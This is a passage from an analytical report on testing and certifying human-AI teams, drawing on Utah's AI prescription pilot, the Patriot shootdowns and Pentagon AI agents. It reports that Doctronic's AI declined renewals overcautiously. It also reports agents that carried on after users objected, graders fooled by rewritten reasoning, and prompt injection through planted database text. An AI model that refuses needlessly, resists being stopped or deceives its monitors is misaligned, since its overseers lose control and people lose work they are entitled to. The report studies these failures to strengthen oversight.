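The other company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what the company must measure at each stage but sets no pass marks. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, so it can decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

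Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first results. When the AI recommended a renewal, Doctronic's doctors agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the renewals the AI recommended.

The second figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the disagreements. Rechecking the cases that the first doctor accepted might have turned some agreements into disagreements. Both figures are below Legion's 98% mark, although the medicines and patients differ. The state has since started an independent review.

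Agreement between the doctor and the AI is also a doubtful measure when the doctor sees the AI's recommendation first and may approve it without reading it. The company could safely test whether the doctor catches errors by adding fictitious patients with wrong prescriptions to the doctor's queue.

Some harms would not appear in case-by-case reviews. In a letter to the state, the Utah Medical Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could look reasonable by itself. Doctronic's proposal sensibly limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. The board still called for the pilot's immediate suspension, and the state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

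### What should stop a pilot

Even a perfect record in the early stages proves little about rare errors. If 100 patients get no dangerous prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients with no dangerous prescription, the limit is 0.6%, or about one renewal in 170. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams but would be far too high for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list.

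Later stages need their own rules, because weekly samples are slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and 1% are seriously wrong. The doctor would need to review about 300 prescriptions, which would take 15 weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error. By then, about 30 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. The sample size should therefore depend on how much harm an error can do.

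Utah could reasonably adopt rules like these for Nolla.

| Stage | What should halt it | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription | A dangerous recommendation, or a doctor who approves several planted errors | Find the cause, then start the 100 patients again |
| Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | A dangerous prescription that reached a patient, or agreement below a mark set in advance | Return to approval in advance |
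| Doctor checks a weekly sample | A serious error in the sample, or a rise in complaints or side effects | Review every recent prescription and return to the second stage |

The first row is strict because, when an error occurs at that stage, the doctor can still stop the prescription and the company learns about the fault before it hurts anyone. The rules also have to be set before the results are known, as NuScale's pass criteria were.

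A change in the AI should also be a reason to go back. Doctors judged that Doctronic's AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A tuned system would approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, and those are likely to be the harder ones. The agreement rate from before the change is little evidence of how well the AI will handle them, so the count of reviewed patients should restart from zero.

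## Patriot missile crews and the US military's test reforms

The US Army also relied on evidence from easier cases when it used Patriot, its main air-defence missile system, in harder ones. Crews had used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and the Army came to trust it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when many friendly aircraft were flying, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

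Patriot did very well against enemy missiles in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. But two of the 11 engagements by US crews, nearly one in five, were against friendly aircraft.

### One switch, two roles

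In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects on the radar but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. Switching to automatic mode lets the computer fire unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (2017) is by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

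Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. Analysts still dispute how well Patriot performed, and there were anecdotal reports that crews had nearly shot down friendly aircraft. The Army was nevertheless confident in the automatic mode after the war, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

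How far a crew should trust such a system depends on the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft. In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile but also mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would report about 13 missiles, four of which would be friendly aircraft. With 900 real missiles and the same number of sorties, it would report about 904, again including four friendly aircraft. If a crew fired at everything the computer reported, about 31% of its targets would be friendly aircraft in the first case and less than 0.5% in the second, even though the software would be equally accurate in both.

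Testers would need about 30,000 ordinary flights without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. They would learn more from a few flights chosen to fool the computer, such as one in which an aircraft with a dead transponder descends towards a Patriot battery.

### The Tornado

That is roughly what happened on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew checked for an *IFF* (identification friend or foe) signal, the coded reply that a friendly aircraft sends automatically when a radar queries it. They got none and fired in self-defence, as their rules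 allowed.

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

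The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, says they had less than ten seconds. The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about the aircraft if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject the computer's label. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

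US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown. But the Defense Science Board notes that IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises, so designers and commanders should have expected some friendly aircraft not to reply.

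### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, which in effect approved the shot.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false report to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

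Central Command's account differs somewhat in that, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it found that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and that headquarters then wrongly designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. In both accounts people acted on a false classification, but the two causes call for different tests. Testers need to run several radars close together if interference created the target, or fly aircraft past the battery if its computer misread a real aircraft.

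An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The officer either did not know or, in a few tense moments, did not remember that an order to prepare would act as an order to fire. Commanders had introduced this arrangement as a safety measure within the previous two weeks. A single rehearsal with a false target, involving both the headquarters and a battery, could have revealed the problem.

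### Which tests could have found the faults

The table groups the faults by where they arose. Some belong in more than one category, because a crew that accepts a false label may be doing what the Army taught it to do.

| Source | Fault | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile fitted a descending Tornado | A component test using friendly flight paths without IFF |
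| Machine | The Tornado's IFF failed without warning its crew | A component test of power failures |
| Machine | Interference produced a false missile | A component test with several radars |
| Crew | Operators accepted false classifications | A team test with planted false missiles |
| Training | Drills did not prepare crews for false alarms | A team test with situations they had not rehearsed |
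| Organisation | An order to prepare launchers made them fire | A team test that included headquarters |
| Organisation | The battery lacked IFF codes and communications equipment | An inspection before it went on duty |
| Organisation | Warnings from earlier tests did not reach the crews | No further test, because testers had already found the problem |

Component tests could therefore have found several important faults. A series of Army tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully fix this, and crews' training and procedures did not reflect it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with MCAS.

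The two shootdowns aren't enough to work out how often crews failed to correct the computer's errors, because the public reviews don't give the number of false targets that crews rejected.

### Why the Army missed the problem

Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors, but the Army's human-factors specialists kept assessing them as if they controlled the system by hand. The specialists looked at displays and controls and asked experienced users for their opinions. Testers concentrated on hardware and software and treated the soldiers' performance as secondary.

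The programme manager had to produce a plan to fix any equipment fault that a test revealed. When a test revealed a fault in training, the Army's evaluator could tell the commands responsible but believed it had no authority to require a plan from them. Many problems that testers had labelled "training issues" therefore remained unsolved.

In 2006, the Army tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems of 2003. Hawley's team found that the test crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard, and that some planners had rewritten parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses. This makes the results almost impossible to interpret, because poor training could explain a failure and an easier test could explain a success. Even with these changes, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were frequent in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded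 that the upgraded system required more of its operators than Army training provided, but such problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the upgrade.

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot was to give operators more involvement and control. It also advised that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", as quoted by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They agree that soldiers should make the firing decisions, but they describe a dilemma. Designers introduce automation because they think it does the job better than people, then leave people in place to overrule it when it is wrong.

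In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley is more pessimistic and says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says developers and users have treated this as requiring little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

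Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode, because operators who had to approve every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack. The Defense Science Board also accepts that defending against heavy attacks requires a largely automatic system. The operator's role should therefore depend on the situation. Automatic fire may be right when hundreds of missiles are coming and few friendly aircraft are nearby, but wrong when there are thousands of friendly flights for each missile. Patriot needed operating limits that reflected this difference, and a way to enforce them.

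### Licences that widen with the evidence

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes licensing military systems much as governments license drivers. A driving licence means that an authority has enough evidence to permit certain activities under certain conditions. A car licence doesn't allow its holder to drive a bus, and it doesn't prove that the holder will never crash. Under *evidence-based licensure*, a system's licence would likewise cover only the missions, environments and ways of working with people for which there was enough evidence.

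One example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. A licensing authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. After more tests, the authority could allow either stronger winds or obstacles, and later both together. Each step needs an assurance case to support claims such as "the drone will not hit obstacles".

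The licence can also specify how much the drone does by itself. Close control by an operator will usually be easier to justify than full autonomy, so the authority can license close control earlier. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Tate adds that an authority might license only certain combinations of people and systems. A Patriot licence could, for example, allow automatic mode only for crews that had passed a test with planted false targets.

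To score such tests, Tate and colleagues propose *normative oracles*, which compare what a system or its operators did with what they ought to have done. Testers don't need to know the best action in advance. It may be hard to choose a route across rough ground but easy to see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. For a Patriot crew, testers could count both shooting at a friendly aircraft and letting a real missile through as failures, because counting only the first would reward a crew that never fired.

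The system can go into service once its first licence covers enough to be useful. Experience in the field then counts as evidence for widening the licence, which the authority can also narrow. Upgrades, learning by the machine and changes in how people use it can require new tests. Tate and colleagues suggest running these periodically, after particular events, or both. If a learning system gets worse, engineers may be able to restore the version that first went into service.

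Patriot's history shows how this approach can go wrong. The original advice against automatic mode worked like a narrow licence, which the Army widened after fighting Scuds in 1991. But that experience was poor evidence of how the system would behave among thousands of friendly flights. An authority therefore has to check whether new evidence comes from the conditions that the wider licence would cover.

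### Testing for readiness

The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on testing military AI in January 2021. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* recommends replacing a "test mindset", in which testers check a system against its functional requirements, with a "readiness mindset". Testers would evaluate the person and the machine as one system and ask whether they can do the job together in the conditions where they will work.

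This changes what testers measure. Speed and accuracy are easy to measure, but they don't show whether a tool solves the operators' real problem, whether operators can use it, or whether they rely on it appropriately. ARLIS gives the example of AI planning tools for air operations developed by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The tools could have scored very well in a component test, but the programme they were meant for did not adopt them. One reported reason was that operators did not understand or trust the plans.

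ARLIS also suggests testing systems in field exercises and war games, and unobtrusively recording how people use them in service. A test that matched how Patriot was used would have simulated crowded airspace, IFF failures and weak communications, with a crew as experienced as those the Army sent.

ARLIS argues that a system needs testing for as long as it keeps learning. Military contractors are usually responsible for a system's performance only until it enters service, after which the military or another contractor maintains it. That arrangement suits a submarine, which is finished on a definite date, better than software that keeps changing. The contract should therefore specify who will pay for and carry out the later tests.

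The two proposals have much in common, but ARLIS is better on how to test people and machines together, while Tate and colleagues are clearer about what should follow from the results. A readiness test has little effect unless someone can withhold a licence, and the evidence for that licence has to cover the crew to be of much use.

### What it would cost

Neither proposal includes a cost estimate, but a rough calculation for the drone shows why the cost could be high. Two kinds of wind, two kinds of terrain and three ways of sharing control make 12 combinations. Testing each with both experienced and inexperienced operators makes 24. If each combination needs 59 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%, the programme needs 1,416 runs, and an update could make some or all of the results obsolete.

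A gradual licence lets the authority begin with the few combinations that matter most. Tate and colleagues also hope to reuse evidence, so that a module approved in one setting need not be assessed from scratch in another. But they acknowledge that little established theory exists on how to combine module licences into a licence for a whole system. Evidence about people will be the hardest to reuse, because an operator's behaviour may change with the workload, the display or the rest of the team.

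ARLIS hopes to save money with "digital twins", computer models of operators that testers could run through many situations. These could help find scenarios worth testing, but ARLIS says that simulation should never completely replace tests with real operators. The results from the simulated patients in Bean's chatbot experiment support this view.

### Finding out why a system acted

If an autonomous vehicle hits a tree, Tate wants testers to be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not register that trees are impassable, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. These faults need different repairs. Tate also argues that a system which consistently acts for the right reasons is more likely to do well in situations that nobody tested.

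The argument is strongest when engineers can inspect the steps. They could have read Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and checked whether a descending Tornado met them. A neural network may have no separate steps for detecting and recognising a tree, and its developer may not let testers examine its internals. Tate and colleagues therefore want developers to plan for this access when they choose a system's architecture, because adding it later could be much harder.

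If testers cannot see a classifier's reasoning, they can change one input at a time and see when its answer changes. For example, they might show it the same flight with and without an IFF reply, or with a slightly steeper descent. This can reveal that the classifier depends too heavily on one clue, but it won't reveal everything else the classifier might depend on, so the licence should stay closer to the conditions that testers have tried. Testing is harder still for AI agents that choose their own steps.

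Testers also need to know why a crew acted as it did. A crew that holds fire may have recognised a false target or may just have been slow. Pausing some simulator runs to ask what the crew believes about the target would help testers tell which, although the questions could make the crew more suspicious in later runs.

### Who can say no

Tate and colleagues leave the licensing decision to a "controlling authority". Tate mentions military boards for weapon and software safety, which already work much like certifying bodies but are not well integrated with other testing. The Patriot case shows that this authority would need power over training as well as equipment.

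A licence could partly solve this without giving testers command over training schools. If the licence covered only crews that had passed a realistic test, a commander with untrained crews could not use the automatic mode until someone trained them. The command responsible for training would then have a strong reason to act on the test results.

In war, a commander may have good reasons to go beyond the licence, for example when a mass attack begins and the only available crew lacks the required training. The rules should state who may allow this and for how long. Otherwise commanders may drop the limits when they are most inconvenient, or crews may keep to them while missiles get through. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but crews often have too little time to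 get permission before a ballistic missile lands, and Hawley observes that it was lucky no more missiles arrived.

### What has become practice

By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened their training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

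The Pentagon issued guidance in 2024 on testing how people and systems work together, and guidebooks in 2025 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental test and evaluation, the testing done while a system is being built. It recommends testing repeatedly and gradually accumulating evidence that a system remains trustworthy, much as Tate and colleagues proposed. But it acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature", so programme managers still have no settled way to measure the teamwork between crew and machine that failed in 2003.

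The office that oversees the Pentagon's operational tests, which use typical troops under realistic combat conditions, has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff reduced to 46, about half the previous number. Testing systems throughout their lives would increase such an office's workload.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI argues that the military should certify AI systems before it awards a contract, because design choices largely fix how well people can oversee a system once it is in use. Patriot's design did limit oversight, since its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision once an engagement had begun. But certification before the contract could not have covered the crews' later training, the missing equipment or the standby arrangement that commanders improvised during the war. The military could require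 a prototype test with typical operators and planted errors before it awards a contract. It would still have to test the finished system with its real crews, and test it again whenever commanders changed how they used it.

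## AI agents in military command

Patriot's computer did one task, using rules that engineers could read. The US military is now introducing *AI agents*, which are programs that use large language models to choose their own steps towards a goal. They use tools such as databases, store information from earlier work and hand tasks to other agents, while officers supervise.

### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will support targeting but will not select or strike targets by themselves. The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and "aggressive timelines", but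 does not describe the tests.

Commanders are to stay in charge of every decision, but they will depend on AI agents for information and options. If the agents overlook a hospital beside a target or never offer the option of waiting, the commander may approve a strike without considering either.

The Pentagon had deployed more than 100,000 AI agents through its GenAI.mil platform by May 2026, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China*. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme expected governing them all to be nearly impossible, as reported in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

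### What the usual tests take for granted

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such promises. They reviewed 26 documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions that these practices rely on about the system under test, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

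| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together new actions as they work |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will get | Agents choose which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools is fixed | The set can grow after approval |
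| Stability | Repeated tests are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Each part behaves in the whole as it did alone | Agents act on one another's free-form messages |
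| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | Agents work fast, in groups, and change over time |

Airborne software certification also relies on several of these premises. If they fail, the argument from the test results to the claims no longer holds, even if the results are accurate and the claims well chosen, because the results describe a different system from the one in the field.

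Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from public documents and a dozen interviews, without testing any agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of them. But other researchers have measured at least one of the weaknesses. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models got unsafe results 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone.

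### A planning system goes to war

One of the five scenarios in the review describes a system that helps a headquarters plan a campaign. The commander sets an objective, and a lead agent divides the work among three others, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The lead agent then combines their plans into possible courses of action. The system stores its earlier plans and revises them without being asked when the enemy moves or the weather changes.

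Suppose testers approve the system after trials that always started with an empty memory and the same databases. On the first day of the campaign, two staffs give it the same problem and get different plans. Neither staff made a mistake, but small early differences affected every later step. Errors can build up in the same way. If each step had a 1% chance of a serious error and no errors were corrected, about 40% of 50-step plans would contain at least one.

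By the third week, the system's memory holds its own guesses as well as reports from the field. In the first week it guessed that a bridge was unusable, and it now plans as if someone had confirmed this. Nobody has changed the software, so the usual procedures do not require a new test. Erasing the memory would restore the system the testers approved, but the staff would lose much of what makes it useful.

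The staff then connect an ally's supply database, which was not part of the trials, so the list of tools in the approval is now out of date. The new database also creates a security risk, because language models can treat retrieved text as instructions. An enemy who planted text in the database might be able to influence the plan.

Next, the three specialised agents each return a sound plan, but the supply plan assumes a brigade will stay where it is until Friday, while the strike plan moves it on Wednesday. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict. Human planners would probably have noticed it while talking to each other, but the lead agent has taken over that coordination.

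Finally, the system gives defending a port priority over the advance. This could be a good response to new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent, and the two would look the same on the screen. The officer who has to approve the plan is now the main safeguard against all these problems.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this system plans campaigns safely". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as the methods mature.

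| Group | Claim |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent is trustworthy in a stated role and setting |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise a bad course of action even if the final answer looks acceptable |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
| Stability | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation |
| Stability | They can find its cause and judge whether it was warranted |
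| Stability | Corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information, in time |
| Composability | Testers have confirmed for the whole system what they found for each agent |
| Composability | They can observe and test the messages between agents |
| Composability | They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread |
| Composability | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the combination |

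The first claim requires a *bounded mission*. Makers of self-driving cars state the roads, weather and speeds their cars are designed for, and the military could do the same for an agent. It might approve the planning system only to draft supply options for one division, using six named databases, for staff to review. War is harder to bound than driving because the enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out.

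Testers check an agent's whole course of action by examining which sources it consulted, which tools it used and in what order. A supply plan can be right by luck if the agent guessed a fuel figure it should have looked up. Another language model can grade thousands of records of these steps, but such graders are easy to fool. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using these graders to find cases worth examining, not for certification.

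A separate program, or guard, can enforce rules during operation, for example by blocking any order to move a unit unless an officer has authorised it. Guards work for rules that engineers can state exactly, but "follow the commander's intent" is not one of them. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that during Army tests of a new command platform, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. A plausible but bad plan would be much harder for such tools to detect.

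To measure variation, testers must run the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory. Suppose 95% of the planning system's runs produce an acceptable plan, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. They would need about 430 runs before the change and 430 after. Software could complete these runs in days if the testers had a reliable way to score the plans. With an officer in every run, they could take months, so repeated testing is much more practical for the AI alone than for the human-AI team.

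The last remedy is to treat the evidence as temporary, so that approval lapses after a set time, or earlier if someone adds a tool or the system's behaviour changes too much. A named person would be responsible for the remaining risk. Between tests, the military could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it a sample of the fielded system's inputs, and compare the two systems' plans. A difference would show that the fielded system had changed, but not that it had become worse, because it may have more information than the frozen copy.

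Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test, and Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. One advantage of a fixed test date is that the military can set it without answering that question.

### The assumption left unassessed

None of the ten claims covers whether officers can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues consider this the largest gap but do not assess it. Doing so would require tests with human subjects, which their review did not cover. It would also require a measured baseline of the system's reliability, which is needed to judge whether an officer relies on the system too much.

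The second reason does not justify waiting until every stability problem is solved. Testers could freeze one version of the agent, give it several weeks of memory, plant errors and measure how officers respond. The results would apply only to that version and would go out of date like the rest of the evidence, but they would be far better than none. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders will stay in charge depends on the only assumption in the review for which nobody has proposed a supporting claim.

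### How people supervise agents now

The best evidence comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden error. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

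Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a failure the checks had caught, but only one of 11 when there was one correct solution in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden errors and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no clear difference. If the same is true of officers, a certificate should require skill at planning and not just hours spent with the software.

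Many people stop reading the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. They read its plans more closely and reject 39% of them.

Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a dangerous command that looked routine. People caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker caught 89%. Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automatic checker the default, and paid testers may care less than people working on their own projects. Even so, the gap is so large that having an officer approve every step looks like a poor use of the officer's attention.

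It might be better for software to check individual actions and officers to review plans, but reviewing a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and found that they often treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. They rarely watched agents at work. Most gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards, which is sensible for unreleased code, but with a military order the check would come too late if the order had already gone out.

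Less frequent approval can also mean that people are supervising differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. This doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, which testers can only find out by planting errors.

Interrupting an agent does not always stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 42 incidents in which a person's attempt to regain control failed. In 25 of them, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. The other 17 involved more autonomous agents, which kept acting after users tried to intervene. These are reported incidents, so they don't measure how often attempts to stop an agent fail.

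Better displays may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Most experience with AI agents is with shorter tasks than planning a campaign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

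### What a supervision test would measure

A test of the planning system would have ordinary staff officers use it throughout a long simulated campaign. Errors would be rare, and the officers would not be told when to expect one. For comparison, other officers would plan the same campaign without agents.

1. *Time to notice.* The clock starts when the error first appears on the screen or in a record that the officer can open, and stops when the officer questions it.
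2. *Time to intervene.* This runs from the officer noticing the problem to the last agent stopping, because agents that have received part of the task may keep working after the lead agent halts.
3. *Agents per supervisor.* The testers add agents until officers start to miss more errors or take too long.
4. *Correct rejections and correct approvals.* The testers need to count both, as they would for a Patriot crew.

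An officer has to notice a wrong order and stop it before the action becomes hard to reverse. Suppose an order to move a unit takes effect ten minutes after it appears on the screen. If an officer takes six minutes to notice that it is wrong, three to decide what to do and two to stop the agents, the unit is already moving. The test should therefore report how many officers were too slow, as well as the average time they took.

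If each agent makes six proposals an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, one officer can check the work of at most five agents. With 20 agents, the officer has 30 seconds for each proposal. This limit could soon matter, because Army Cyber Command has mapped out a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

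An approval rate does not measure how well officers catch errors. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 proposals, 30 of them wrong. If one rejects exactly those 30 and the other rejects 30 at random, both approve 97%, but the second catches only about one error. Richard and colleagues also want records of which recommendations officers reject and why.

The testers should also leave things out, for example by removing the best option from the list or cutting the agents off from an important source. Officers who judge only what is on the screen will fail this part of the test, and they might also overlook what is missing from a real list of targets.

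Testers might plant only one error per officer so that it comes as a surprise. They would then need about 100 officers to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share who catch the error. Comparing teams of five agents per officer with teams of 20 would take about 200 officers, which is a large study but a manageable one for an organisation with 100,000 agents.

### Field early or wait

Some officials and analysts think the military has already waited too long. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, called the Pentagon's access to advanced AI "a necessity" and "long overdue" in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Human staffs are slow and make mistakes too, so waiting has drawbacks. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One of seeing agents do weeks of analysts'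 work in an afternoon.

The need for test evidence is also a good argument for limited early use. Some of that evidence can only come from service, because a laboratory cannot easily reproduce months of accumulated memory or the shortcuts that a real staff will invent.

Early use also changes the supervisors, which is a reason to wait. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents for long periods lose the skills and attention that oversight requires. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could also train future agents badly. Their position paper does not measure how fast supervisors of agents lose skill and attention, but the Polish colonoscopy study and Anthropic's results are reasons to take the argument seriously. Early success can also mislead commanders, as it did with Patriot. A year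 of good supply plans in peacetime would be weak evidence of how the system would handle targeting under attack.

People disagree partly because they have different uses in mind. When staff have hours to check a supply plan and can still reverse it the next day, early use can teach the military a lot at little risk, provided that the headquarters keeps enough planners to work without the agents. An evidence-based licence could first cover such uses and be widened later.

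Targeting is different because a strike is irreversible. A commander who receives options within seconds can still take longer to decide, and if agents save three hours of analysis, the staff could use one of them for checks and still be faster. But the Pentagon wants Agent Network to shorten the time between identifying a development and acting on it, which puts pressure on staff to cut that hour of checks. Until officers have caught planted errors and missing options at a rate set in advance, the military should keep agents out of urgent targeting decisions or require staff to verify each target using sources that the agents did not choose.

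## How a certification regime could be built from these cases

Aviation, nuclear power, road transport and medicine each have only part of a system for certifying human-AI teams. The table compares six arrangements.

| Case | What gets approval | The people | Test of the team | Monitoring in use | What can end or reopen approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
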